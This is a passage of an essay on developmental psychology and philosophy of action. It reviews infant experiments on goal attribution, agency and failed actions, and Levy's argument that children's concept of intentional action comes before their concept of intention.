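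Spelke has since argued that adults use a richer concept than the core concept of an agent when they think of people acting on objects for each other's sake. She calls it the "social agent", meaning someone who acts on objects to achieve social goals. In her view, it is the first concept that infants acquire beyond the core systems, and they acquire it as they begin to learn their native language. Tatone and Pomiechowska (2024), in *Questioning the nature and origins of the "social agent" concept*, dispute this on empirical and theoretical grounds. They propose that a specialised mechanism, which works before language, may enable infants to understand interactions that involve an object, such as one person giving something to another. Infants would have to build the idea of a giver from simpler ideas if Spelke is right, whereas "agent" may cover several concepts that were separate from the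 start if Tatone and Pomiechowska are. On either view, infants who grasp who is acting on what may not yet grasp why people do things for each other.

Szilvia Biro and Leslie's 2007 model gives learning a larger role. It proposes that infants begin with a core idea of a goal-directed agent, triggered by a few cues, including self-propulsion, reaching the same end by different routes, and having a noticeable effect on something. Infants then learn which other features go with these cues, such as faces or hands, and come to expect anything with those features to have goals. Eventually, as Steward notes, a child can recognise an action that involves no movement, such as standing still in a game of musical statues. Biro and Leslie tested infants with a wooden rod that approached one of two toys. Twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to the rod if it moved by itself and had a visible effect on the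 toy. Six-month-olds did so only if the rod's approach also varied.

Jessica Cicchino, Richard Aslin and David Rakison (2011) found that an infant wearing a head-mounted camera saw people make other things move about three times as often as he saw people simply moving themselves. In habituation experiments, infants came to expect, between ten and fourteen months, that an object that had made another one move could also move by itself. Even at fourteen months, they did not expect a self-moving object to make other things move unless it had further signs of being animate. These findings pose a problem for Premack and Leslie, who have infants start from self-motion and work out the rest from there, but they fit an account on which infants learn most about what they see most often.

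### The jumping circle

Adults often describe moving shapes on a screen as if they were people. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues tested whether infants see such shapes as having goals. The infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach and touch a large circle. Once the infants had habituated to this event, the experimenters removed the rectangle. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle. Infants of nine and twelve months looked longer at the familiar jump than at the direct path. Infants in Brandone and Wellman's later experiment likewise looked longer when a hand kept reaching as if over a barrier that had been removed.

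Csibra and Gergely, in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain this result by what they call the teleological stance. An infant who takes this stance relates three things: a piece of behaviour, a goal, and the physical constraints, such as obstacles. A *principle of rational action* connects them. An outcome can explain a piece of behaviour only if the behaviour seems the most justifiable way of reaching that outcome in the circumstances. Applied to the circles, the reasoning would go roughly as follows:

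1. The infant sees the small circle jump and end up touching the large one, and sees that the rectangle is in the way.
2. She considers whether contact with the large circle would explain the jump. It would, because the rectangle blocks the straight path and the jump is the shortest way round.
3. She takes contact with the large circle to be the goal.
4. When the rectangle disappears, she keeps the goal and updates the constraints. The shortest way to the large circle is now a straight line.
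5. She therefore expects the circle to go straight, and the jump surprises her.

In a control condition, other infants saw the small circle make the same jumps, but the rectangle stood behind it and blocked nothing. For them, the reasoning fails at the second step, because the circle did not need to jump to reach the large one. These infants looked equally long at the jump and the straight path in the test, which makes it hard to explain the main result by a general fondness for watching jumps. The control also counts against explaining the result by the circle's liveliness, because in both conditions the circle started by itself, changed direction, and swelled and shrank in turn with the large circle.

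The five steps require only the infant's own view of where the rectangle is and where the circle could end up, and none of them refers to the circle's mental states. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that follows it, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a state of the chicken that precedes it. They argue that children start with the first kind of explanation and extend it to the second when they meet behaviour that the actual situation doesn't justify, such as pretending or acting on a false belief. The child can then make sense of the behaviour by supposing that the agent represents the world as different from how it is, and by treating the goals it represents as desires and the constraints it represents as beliefs.

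Looking times cannot prove that infants interpret actions without attributing mental states. Csibra and Gergely conceded that their evidence is compatible with infants' attributing desires to the circle. They favoured the simpler reading, that infants do not, partly because they knew of no independent evidence that nine-month-olds understand mental states as representations. They also proposed testing children with autism who fail tests of understanding beliefs. If the teleological stance is only shorthand for thinking about minds, these children should also do badly with the jumping circle. Csibra and Gergely predicted that they would do well, but nobody had run the experiment when the two wrote in 1998.

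### Whether agents or goals come first

Even on the simpler reading, it is unclear whether the infant sees the circle as an agent before she attributes a goal to it. Biro and her co-authors use an experiment by Philippe Rochat and colleagues to show why she might do one without the other. Infants watched a disc dart about unpredictably while another disc followed it at a steady speed. They could distinguish this chase from a film in which the discs made the same movements independently of each other. The fleeing disc looks more like a self-mover, since nothing outside it seems to determine where it goes next. The pursuer could be a heat-seeking device, but it is the one that keeps adjusting its path to reach something.

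Biro and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways in which infants might connect self-motion with goals. Infants might attribute goals only to things they see moving by themselves. They might instead attribute goals to most moving things, except those that clearly do not move by themselves. Or self-motion might only make them readier to see a goal when the behaviour is ambiguous.

Csibra and colleagues tested the first possibility in 1999, in a study of what they called goal attribution without agency cues. This time, the small circle flew in from beyond the edge of the screen, so infants could not see what had set it moving. It followed an arc, like a thrown ball, and always landed beside the same target. The rectangular obstacle in the middle varied in height from trial to trial, and the circle always flew just high enough to clear it. When the experimenters removed the obstacle, infants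 of nine and twelve months again looked longer at the arc than at a straight path. In a control condition, the rectangle hung in the air and left room for a straight path underneath. The arc still rose and fell with the rectangle's height, but it was no longer efficient, and infants formed no expectation about what the circle would do next. In the first condition, infants had apparently attributed a goal to the circle without seeing any sign that it moved by itself.

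The infants might still have assumed that the object had started moving by itself. To exclude this, Biro and colleagues showed 42 twelve-month-olds a similar film in which a yellow circle came in from the side and hit a stationary red one, sending it flying over the obstacle, so the red circle plainly had not started by itself. Once the obstacle was gone, infants still looked longer when the red circle flew along the arc than when it went straight. The difference was statistically significant but not large. The experiment also had no separate control group, so it depends partly on the 1999 control to rule out a preference for arcs.

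A second experiment, with 83 twelve-month-olds, tested whether self-motion matters when there are no other clues. The red circle now moved in a straight line to a blue one, which could be a purposeful approach or just rolling. For half the infants, the red circle set off the moment the yellow circle hit it. For the other half, it set off half a second after contact, which gives adults the impression that it moves by itself. In the test, the experimenters put an obstacle in the red circle's path, and the circle either jumped over the obstacle or bumped into it. In a third version, the circle hopped although there was no obstacle.

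The infants who had seen an immediate start looked about equally long at all three events. Those who had seen a delay looked longer at the pointless hop than at the jump or the bump, but did not distinguish between those two. No hypothesis had predicted this. Biro and colleagues suggested afterwards that infants had two possible goals in mind, reaching the blue circle or getting away from the yellow one, and that the jump suited the first and the bump the second. In support, they found that the more an infant's looking time for the hop exceeded that for the jump, the more it exceeded that for the bump, with a correlation of 0.825. This support is weaker than it looks because both differences contain the same looking time for the hop, which would produce a positive correlation even if infants responded at random. The safer conclusion is that twelve-month-olds treat an apparent self-starter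 differently from an object that something else has knocked into motion.

Biro and colleagues concluded that infants can attribute a goal to something without first classifying it as human or as an agent. On their view, infants' ideas of a human, an agent and a goal-directed action are independent at first, and infants connect them as they learn that most things that pursue goals are people or other things that move on their own.

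This conclusion threatens the agency-first view less than it may seem to, because Biro and colleagues use "agent" to mean "self-mover". Someone who uses the word for anything that acts can reply that an infant who sees the circle as acting for a goal already sees it as an agent. The concepts of agency and of a goal would then arrive together, and both could still precede the concept of intention. Golinkoff's order would still hold, although infants would no longer need to identify the doer first.

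The reply assumes that an infant who sees a goal also sees a doer. But the teleological stance relates behaviour to a goal and constraints, and does not include an agent. An infant could see that a movement makes sense as a way over an obstacle without thinking that somebody is making it. To show that she thinks of a doer, experimenters would need evidence that she tracks the same individual across occasions and expects its past behaviour to be relevant to what it does now. If infants can see goals without seeing doers, then the concept of goal-directed behaviour comes first in development, and the concepts of agency and intention come later.

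A defender of agents could suggest that the infants attributed the goal to whatever launched the flying circle. For infants who watched the circle fly in from off-screen, that would be an unseen thrower, and for those who saw the yellow circle knock the red one over the obstacle, it would be the yellow circle. When somebody throws a ball just high enough to clear a wall, the aim likewise belongs to the thrower, and Saxe's infants expected a hand behind a flying beanbag. Infants who made this attribution would still expect a straight path once the obstacle had gone, so their looking times would be the same as if they had attributed the goal to the flying circle itself. This explanation is speculative, especially for nine-month-olds, since Saxe's youngest infants were ten months old. But if it is right, the infants did assign the goal to an agent, although not to the object the experimenters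 had in mind.

An external source of motion may also stop infants from seeing a goal. Rapport Munro and colleagues describe experiments in which infants treated a featureless object as an agent when it moved in a goal-directed way, but not when it made the same movement with a rod attached that extended out of view. Perhaps infants are stricter when the only sign of a goal is that an object moves towards one target rather than another. The launched circle gave them more evidence of a goal, because its path fitted each new obstacle. This explanation would agree with Biro and colleagues' suggestion that self-motion matters most when the behaviour is ambiguous.

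### When self-motion is not enough

Self-motion might be sufficient for seeing a goal even if it is not necessary, but the evidence on this is less clear. Kyoko Kamewari and colleagues (2005) showed infants of six and a half months a person, a humanoid robot or a moving box going around an obstacle. The infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box, although the box moved by itself. Csibra then repeated the experiment with a box that sometimes passed the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, and even six-month-olds attributed a goal to it.

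Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) found that infants of five and a half months attributed a goal to a self-propelled box. They used a method psychologists had developed with reaching hands. The box repeatedly approached one of two toys, and the experimenters then swapped the toys' positions. Using a similar method, however, Y. Alpha Shimizu and Susan Johnson (2004) found that infants attributed a goal to an unfamiliar oval object only if, besides moving, it responded to another's behaviour and turned on its axis, as if choosing between the toys.

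Responding to others is not always enough either. Beier and Carey (2013) had infants of twelve to thirteen months watch a faceless object respond to an experimenter. The infants then turned to look where the object seemed to be attending, but only in some conditions. This suggested that it mattered whether the infants could see the exchange as social, which a regular connection between two events does not guarantee. Adults who saw the same events described the object in psychological terms in a similar subset of conditions.

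Rapport Munro and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees respond to the same cues. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo moved through a virtual landscape by touching a screen, and received fruit when they caught a virtual pig or boar. In some trials, a competitor, either a monkey or a geometric shape, took the prey first. It either travelled to the prey or stayed still beside it while the prey fell over. The experimenters recorded whether the chimpanzee reacted emotionally to the competitor, most often by banging on its image.

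Across 240 such trials for each animal, the chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes. Whether the competitor travelled made no significant difference overall, although the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.06) and it mattered for two of the six chimpanzees individually. Frustration at losing would not explain why they mostly did not react to the shapes. In trials where the competitor left the prey alone, the chimpanzees also reacted to a monkey 24 times but to a shape only twice, and they sometimes delayed collecting the prey to approach the monkey and bang on it.

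The researchers conclude that chimpanzees recognise agents by animal features and, like humans, do not treat everything that moves by itself as an agent. But the difference could have other causes. The monkeys walked while the shapes slid rigidly across the ground, and even the stationary monkeys bobbed their heads slightly. The same chimpanzees had previously competed against a moving virtual elephant and gorilla, so they may already have learned that things shaped like animals take their prey. The shapes also did not adjust their paths to an obstacle, the behaviour that led infants to attribute a goal to a circle. A shape that did so would be a fairer test of whether chimpanzees, too, can attribute a goal to something that does not look like an animal.

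## When infants begin to represent intentions

An infant who sees a hand reach for a ball and grasp it can tell what the reach was for from where it ended, without having to think of the person as having the ball in mind. Levy argues in *The Priority of Intentional Action* that infants who identify the goal of a completed action understand that actions have goals, but may not yet understand that agents have them.

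When an action succeeds, its result matches the intention behind it, so psychologists look for cases where the two differ. A woman might try to pull a toy apart but lose her grip, or accidentally knock over a cup with her elbow. An infant who then pulls the toy apart herself, or who treats the accident differently from a deliberate push, may be responding to more than the visible result.

### Reaching for one toy rather than another

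In the most widely used reaching experiment, infants watch successful actions. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand grasping one of two toys, say a ball rather than a bear, until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions. In the test, the hand either took a new path to the ball or its old path to the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when it went to the bear, even though that path was familiar. *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of Desire Reports Is Robust to Conflict* reports that five-month-olds showed the same pattern more weakly, and that infants did not look longer when a non-human grasping device reached for the new toy.

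In a 1999 follow-up, the hand dropped onto the toy so that the back of the hand touched it. Infants of five and nine months showed no sign of expecting the hand to return to the same toy. Levy concludes that infants distinguish purposeful from accidental contact. But infants may simply pay more attention to what a hand grasps, because a grasp often has an effect, such as moving the toy, and a limp touch usually doesn't. Levy replies that this cannot explain the 1998 result, because the hand grasped a toy in both test events.

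### Whether infants need to have acted themselves

Infants usually start reaching for things between three and five months. Before that, they tend to look equally long at both of Woodward's test events. In 2005, Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds Velcro-covered mittens, which let them pick up toys by swiping at them. These infants then expected a person wearing the same kind of mitten to keep reaching for the same toy. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, report that infants who had only watched someone else use the mittens formed no such expectation. Ten-month-olds who had practised fetching a toy with a cane were later sensitive to the goal of another person using a cane, while those who had only watched the training were not.

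These results suggest that infants understand other people's goals by drawing on their own experience of pursuing goals. But infants also attribute goals to boxes and circles, whose movements they have never made. *Motor Activation During the Prediction of Nonexecutable Actions in Infants* reports that the motor system of nine-month-olds becomes active when they predict actions they cannot perform. This activity therefore does not seem to depend on matching what they see to a movement they can already make.

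Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, offer a different explanation of why three-month-olds fail Woodward's test. A person who always reaches for the same toy in the same place could be trying to get the toy or to reach the place. Older infants have learned that reaches are usually for objects, but three-month-olds may not know which goal to expect. If so, they should pass the test when the reaches they see fit only one of the two goals.

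The researchers tested this in five experiments with three-month-olds who could not yet reach for things. Whenever the actor touched an object, the objects changed colour and a bell rang, because earlier work suggested that infants of this age understand a reach better when it has an effect. The objects then appeared in new positions, and the actor touched either a different object or an object in a different place.

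| Infants | What they saw first | Looking time, different object | Looking time, different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| 24 | Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 seconds | 9.5 seconds |
| 24 | Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 seconds | 13.2 seconds |
| 24 | The same, but with new paths to both places in the test | 9.3 seconds | 15.0 seconds |
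| 24 | An arm falling limply on one object in two places, while the actor looked away | 11.4 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

The infants apparently inferred whichever goal the reaches supported, and none when the evidence was ambiguous. The limp arm set off the same colours and sounds as a reach, so the infants were not just learning which object produced the effects. But with the limp arm, the actor looked away, did not control the movement, and touched the object with the back of his hand. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered.

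The mittens may have worked by giving infants evidence about what reaching does, since a toy that sticks to a hand moves with it. Liu and Almeida (2023), in *Knowing before doing*, review two apparently conflicting sets of findings, in which three-month-olds need training in some conditions but not in others. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, in *Exploring infant action processing*, likewise allow that infants may benefit from the causal or statistical information they get during training rather than from the arm movements themselves.

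Infants therefore do not seem to need experience of reaching to see a reach as having a goal, although practice may help them learn what reaches are usually for. But even three-month-olds have kicked, sucked and turned their heads to look at things, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether a creature that had never acted could understand that others act.

### Failed and accidental actions

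Andrew Meltzoff's 1995 experiment with 18-month-olds was the first well-known test with failed actions. Some infants saw an adult complete an action, such as pulling the ends off a toy dumbbell. Others saw the adult try and fail, with a hand slipping off one end. When the infants were given the toys, both groups were about equally good at completing the action. Those who had seen only the failure did what the adult had been trying to do, even though they had never seen it done.

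Meltzoff also tested whether the failed attempt had only drawn attention to the ends of the dumbbell, and the infants had then discovered for themselves that it came apart. He showed another 60 infants either a person or a mechanical device making the same unsuccessful movements. Infants were six times as likely to pull the dumbbell apart after watching the person. This counts against the simplest version of the alternative explanation, but the device was unfamiliar, and infants may have been too interested in it to learn much about the dumbbell.

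Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello repeated the test in 1999 with infants of 12 and 18 months. The older infants completed the failed actions, as Meltzoff's had. The 12-month-olds reproduced an action only if they had seen the adult complete it, so they were able and willing to imitate. But to complete a failed action, an infant has to work out an action she has never seen and then carry it out. She might understand what the adult was trying to do and still be unable to do it herself.

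In 1998, Malinda Carpenter, Nameera Akhtar and Tomasello tested whether infants copy accidental actions as readily as intentional ones. Twenty infants aged 14 to 18 months watched an adult do two things to an object, after which something interesting happened. The adult said "There!" after one action, as if she had meant it, and "Oops!" after the other, as if it were an accident. The infants then copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones. They may have understood that the adult had not meant to do the accidental ones, or they may have learned that "Oops!" follows actions one should not repeat, which requires no concept of intention.

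Younger infants respond to failure in tests that do not require imitation. In *Unwilling versus unable*, an adult repeatedly handed toys to an infant but sometimes failed to hand one over, either because she was unwilling (for example, she teased the infant with it) or because she was unable (for example, she dropped it). Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as reaching or looking away, when the adult was unwilling. Six-month-olds showed no difference. The infant got no toy in either case, so not getting one cannot explain the difference in the older infants' reactions. But an adult who teases also behaves differently from one who fumbles, and a nine-month-old may have learned to find teasing annoying without thinking about what the adult intends.

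Brandone and Wellman's experiment with the hand and the barrier compares failure and success more directly, because it included both a successful reach and one that went over the barrier but fell short of the ball. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* reports that infants of 10 and 12 months recognised the goal of both successful and failed reaches. After the barrier was removed, eight-month-olds looked longer at the old arcing reach only if the earlier reach had succeeded. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that infants understand the goals of successful actions before those of failed ones.

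Eight-month-olds do not necessarily lack a concept that ten-month-olds have. Seeing a hand stop short of a ball gives an infant less evidence about the goal than seeing it pick the ball up. Eight-month-olds might be able to think of unreached goals but need clearer clues to identify them. Ten-month-olds have also seen more reaches, so they may find it easier to infer how an unfinished one would have ended.

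A similar change appears around the same age when infants have to connect an action with what a person did beforehand. Phillips, Wellman and Spelke (2002), in *Infants' ability to connect gaze and emotional expression to intentional action*, showed infants a woman looking happily at one of two toy kittens. A screen closed for two seconds, then opened to show her holding a kitten. Twelve-month-olds recognised that she was likely to pick up the kitten she had looked at, but eight-month-olds did not. Each group had only 16 infants. The 12-month-olds must have related the woman's earlier attitude to her later action, so they did more than infer her goal from the result. However, her look suggests a liking for the kitten more than a decision to pick it up.

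### How well the findings hold up

Novelty and violated expectations are hard to separate in looking-time studies. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) analysed 76 published and unpublished studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They found that perceptual and conceptual novelty independently affect how long infants look. Conceptual surprise therefore contributes to the results in the field as a whole, but looking times in any particular study may partly reflect how the events look.

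According to *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016), many laboratories have repeated Woodward's looking-time result. Attempts to repeat a related finding about prediction have been much less successful. In 2012, Erin Cannon and Woodward showed 11-month-olds a hand that repeatedly grasped the same one of two objects. They then swapped the objects, and the hand reached out but stopped before it was clear which one it was heading for. An eye tracker showed that the infants looked ahead to the object the hand had grasped before, in its new place, as if they expected the hand to go there.

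Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to replicate this result in two laboratories. The first ran five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, starting with films of an animated fish and changing them step by step until they closely resembled the original films of a hand. The second tested 34 eleven-month-olds. Across all six experiments, the infants looked ahead 423 times to the old place and 258 times to the old object. The researchers concluded that infants of this age anticipate paths and not goals.

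The experiment closest to the original supports a weaker conclusion. Its 32 infants looked 66 times to the old place and 44 times to the old object. This difference was significant when the researchers counted all the looks, but that test treats several looks by one infant as independent. The difference was not significant when they compared each infant's scores, and in an analysis like Cannon and Woodward's the infants performed at chance. The experiment therefore failed to find that infants anticipate goals, but it is not good evidence that they anticipate paths. The evidence that they anticipate paths comes mainly from combining the experiments.

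The second laboratory also tested 35 adults, and they too expected the hand to return to the old place. Adults know that people reach for things because they want them, so the film seems to be a poor test of whether someone understands goals. Ganglmayer and colleagues point out that viewers saw only a hand from above, on a plain background. In some studies that showed the whole person, infants did look ahead to the goal.

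Moritz Daum and colleagues had already found, in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, that looking times and predictions can diverge in the same infants. Nine-month-olds watched an animated agent travel to one of two targets, and then the experimenters swapped the targets. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the new target, as Woodward's infants had. But before the agent reappeared from behind a screen, they tended to look for it at the old location. Infants can therefore show the looking-time result even when they fail to predict an action by its goal.

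The failed replication still weakens the evidence overall, because psychologists often describe long looking times as surprise at a violated prediction. If infants do not predict that the hand will go to the old toy, they may only notice afterwards that the hand and the toy do not fit what they saw before, which is a more modest ability than anticipating what a person will do. However, the replication did not test failed or accidental actions, so the evidence from studies of those actions must be judged separately.

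### Three readings of the same data

Some psychologists explain the results by *behavioural rules*. They propose that infants learn regularities in how things move, without thinking of goals or minds. For example, infants might learn that a thing that has repeatedly followed a path will keep to it unless a straighter one opens up. If so, infants' expectations should follow what they have seen most often and not extend far beyond it. The infants who looked ahead to the old place fit this prediction well.

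The rules are less able to explain Luo and Baillargeon's experiment with the self-propelled box. Infants expected the box to keep approaching a cone if a cylinder had also been present from the start. If the cylinder was added only later, they had no expectation about which object the box would approach. An association between the box and the cone should have been equally strong in both cases. Infants also extend what they have learned to new objects. *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds saw someone choose a red female doll over a blue truck, and then expected her to choose a blue male doll over a red truck.

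A defender of the lean reading can add a rule to explain each of these results. Levy objects that the list of rules becomes very long, that young infants have had little chance to learn some of them, and that they explain findings only once the findings are known. He quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who wrote in 2018 that most researchers now think there are too many infant studies, with too many variations in method, for the lean reading to be plausible. This argument depends on the studies being reliable, and the failed replications make it less secure than it once seemed.

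Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly proposed a second reading in 2013, on which infants attribute goals without attributing intentions, beliefs or desires. They call it a *minimal theory of mind*, and it has four principles:

1. Bodily movements form units directed to goals.
2. An agent has to encounter an object before she can act on it. Roughly, this means that the object has been in her view.
3. An agent has to register an object's correct location to act on it successfully. She registers it where she last encountered it, so a registration can be out of date.
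4. An agent who sets out to act on an object goes to the place where she registers it.

These principles let an infant predict that someone will look for a toy where she last saw it, even if it has moved, without thinking of her as having a *belief*, which could combine with any number of other beliefs and desires. The theory therefore predicts that infants will do well in simple cases and badly when they have to consider how an agent thinks of an object, or how several of her mental states interact.

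In the first principle of Butterfill and Apperly's account, a goal is the function of a movement. In the simplest version, a reach has the function of getting hold of a ball if reaches of that type have done so in the past and this one occurs partly because they did. A movement can have a function it fails to fulfil, just as a corkscrew that breaks the cork is still for removing corks. So infants could understand that a failed reach was for getting the ball without locating that goal in anyone's mind or attributing an intention. This weakens the inference that infants who understand failed actions represent intentions.

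Michael and Christensen object that the first principle does not explain how infants work out the goal of a movement. Someone who reaches for a tap probably wants to turn it on if it is off, and off if it is running. To identify the goal, an observer has to consider the situation, and infants seem able to do this. In one experiment, 12-month-olds saw a person pull one of two cloths to get the toy lying on it. When the toys changed places, the infants expected her to pull the other cloth. They did not expect this if the toys had been lying beside the cloths, where pulling would not have helped.

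The first principle also relates a goal to a movement and leaves out the agent, which matters for whether infants who see a goal also see a doer. In 2007, Jennifer Buresh and Woodward showed infants of 9 and 12 months one person repeatedly choosing one of two toys, then tested them with a different person. The infants had no expectation about what the second person would choose. They apparently took the first person's choices as evidence about her, not about the toys. This suggests that by nine months, infants assign goals to individual agents. Butterfill and Apperly could add agents to their first principle, but Michael and Christensen doubt that such a simple system could keep track of each agent's preferences.

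The third reading attributes much more to infants. Baillargeon and colleagues argue that infants are born with a system for explaining actions by mental states, including preferences, knowledge and false beliefs. On their account, infants expect agents to act efficiently and consistently with those states. Carruthers also holds that infants can represent all the basic kinds of mental state, typically by about six months. On this reading, even young infants should take into account what an agent wants, knows and wrongly believes. In one experiment, a woman could reach two toys equally easily but could see only one. Sixteen-month-olds expected her to take the one she could see, although a small screen hid both toys from the infants.

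This reading may rely too heavily on preferences. Baillargeon and colleagues hold that infants who have seen an agent approach the only object present cannot tell whether the agent likes that object, and so do not know what it will do when another appears. But *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that nine-month-olds expected an agent to keep pursuing its earlier target when new objects appeared, provided that its earlier action had been an efficient way to reach that target. Infants can apparently attribute a goal without knowing what the agent prefers.

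The evidence that infants understand false beliefs is also weaker than it once seemed. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated an influential eye-tracking study with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, and two of the original researchers took part. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the agent's actions, so the test could not show whether the children understood her beliefs. This removes one of the main pieces of evidence for the rich reading, but it does not refute the other false-belief studies, many of which used different methods.

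The difference between 8 and 10 months is a problem for the rich reading, on which infants can attribute every basic mental state by six months. A defender could say that the younger infants have the concept of intention but find failed reaches too hard to interpret. Levy suggests another reply, that infants might understand desires and beliefs early and intentions later, since these concepts need not appear together. If defenders accept this, the rich reading is compatible with his claim that children grasp intentional action before they grasp intentions.

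The simplest reading of the results with successful actions seems to be that infants attribute goals to agents without attributing minds to them. This reading can also fit the results with failed reaches, but it is harder to reconcile with the later findings about individual preferences and what agents can see. Infants may move gradually from representing goals to representing mental states during the first two years, in which case no single reading would be correct for every age.

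### Whether an unreached goal is an intention

Brandone and Wellman argue that to understand a failed action, infants must look beyond the movement itself. Levy takes this to mean that infants track the goal as the agent has it in mind, which he equates with the agent's intention. But infants who see someone reach for a ball and fail to get it might think only of what the movement is for, or they might think that the person *wants* the ball. A desire explains a failed reach as well as an intention does, and someone can want a ball without having settled on getting it.

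Intentions in Bratman's sense also require people to work out means and keep their plans consistent. Infants show some understanding of means, as when they expect a person to pull the cloth with the toy on it. They may also expect a kind of consistency. In *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, nine-month-olds saw two hands that could belong to one person or to two. One hand collected blocks, and the other then stopped it from taking another. The researchers conclude that infants assume individual agents act coherently, and so do not expect one person to frustrate her own goal.

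This comes closer to intention than an understanding of desire does, because people often have conflicting desires but try not to have conflicting intentions. Still, a person whose left hand blocks her right is interfering with something she is doing at that moment. Planning also requires consistency over time, as when someone declines a Saturday invitation because she has decided to spend the day at the beach. An infant could see a conflict between present actions without any idea of a conflict between plans.

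Infants also seem to consider outcomes that have not occurred. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 104 infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches to reach its goals. Although the agent never fell in, the infants expected it to avoid deeper trenches and inferred which goal it preferred from how much danger it accepted. They could apparently compare the value of a goal with the risk of pursuing it. This ability helps them understand why someone would choose one action over another, but it does not require the idea that the person has made a decision and will stick to it.

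A better test would separate an intention from a desire for the same thing. Suppose a girl decides to fetch a ball from the garden, but her brother throws it to her before she gets there. She now has the ball she wanted without having fetched it as she intended. A child who understood intentions as plans should be able to tell that the girl got what she wanted but didn't carry out her plan. In all the infant experiments described here, the agent either carries out the intended action and gets the desired object, or does neither.

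Levy also cites experiments in which three-year-olds, and sometimes two-year-olds, distinguished intentional from unintentional actions when experimenters asked about them. He argues that the ability behind these answers probably develops earlier, because answering also requires language and self-control. Even if he is right, distinguishing deliberate actions from accidents is not the same as understanding plans either.

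The problem is worse because Levy's argument concerns prior intentions. The person whose reach falls short is already acting, and nothing in the experiment shows that she decided beforehand to get the ball. If ten-month-olds understand only what someone is now trying to do, they do not yet have the concept of a prior intention, and children would acquire it later than Levy supposes. The concept of agency would still come first, by an even longer interval, but the failed-reach experiment would no longer show when children acquire the concept of a prior intention.

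## Whether the order of learning shows the order of the concepts

A small child may think of a grandmother as a grey-haired woman who visits on Sundays and brings sweets. The child can pick out grandmothers before she knows clearly what a parent is. An adult understands a grandmother as the mother of somebody's parent, so the adult concept depends on the concept of a parent, even though the child learned the word "grandmother" first. Similarly, even if children recognise purposive action months before they recognise intentions, adults might still understand acting intentionally in terms of intentions.

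In *The Priority of Intentional Action*, Levy tries to infer the order of the concepts from the order in which people learn them. He models his argument on an earlier one about knowledge and belief, and tries to avoid the objections to that earlier argument.

### The model: knowledge and belief

Philosophers have traditionally treated knowledge as true belief that meets some further condition, such as being well founded. If the concept of belief is part of the concept of knowledge, children should not be able to think of people as knowing things before they can think of them as believing things. Timothy Williamson, who rejects the traditional analysis, remarked in a 2000 footnote that children seem to learn the two concepts in the opposite order. Nagel's *Knowledge as a Mental State* developed this remark into an argument that the concept of knowledge is prior to the concept of belief.

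Some of her evidence comes from a study of more than 200,000 utterances by children up to the age of six, in which "know" appeared in over 70 per cent of their claims about what people know or think, and "think" in 26 per cent. Other evidence comes from experiments. In 1986, Juergen Hogrefe, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner found that 39 per cent of three-year-olds could reliably say whether a character knew something, but only 6 per cent could answer questions about a character's false belief. By the age of five, the figures were 88 and 76 per cent.

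The psychological evidence is disputed. Rose (2015), in *Belief is prior to knowledge*, reviewed it and found support for the opposite order. Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, concludes that it does not establish either order, and raises three problems:

- A child who has a concept may fail a test of it because the test also demands something else. Most three-year-olds give the wrong answer when asked where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. In a 1991 study, most gave the right answer when the experimenters asked where she would look *first*.
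- Researchers may apply a double standard. Many deny that three-year-olds understand belief because these children do not seem to grasp that a mind can represent the world wrongly. But knowledge is also a way of representing the world, so by this standard three-year-olds do not understand knowledge either. If it is enough to grasp that people can represent the world differently, they seem to understand both.
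- Many tests cannot distinguish the two concepts. Someone who knows that the marble is in the basket also believes that it is there, and will look in the same place either way.

Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, objects that even if Nagel were right that children can represent knowledge before belief, they might later come to represent knowledge as something that includes belief. They would then have rebuilt their early concept, as children do with the concept of a grandmother.

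### Levy's argument

Levy sets out the parallel argument in five steps:

1. If children grasp acting intentionally before they grasp intending, then acting intentionally is the prior concept, unless neither concept is prior or there is a break between the early concepts and the mature ones.
2. Children do grasp acting intentionally before they grasp intending.
3. There is no such break.
4. It is not credible that neither concept is prior.
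5. So acting intentionally is prior to intending.

He assumes that concepts are mental representations. If they are abstract meanings, as the rival view holds, it is unclear what we could learn about how they are related from the age at which children acquire them.

Given that assumption, the first premise is hard to deny. If a child grasps intentional action but not intention, it is possible to grasp the first without the second. If her concept of intentional action stays the same as she grows up, it does not depend on the concept of intention in adulthood either. So either the concept of intentional action is prior or neither concept is. The fourth premise rules out the possibility that neither is, so the concept of intentional action is prior.

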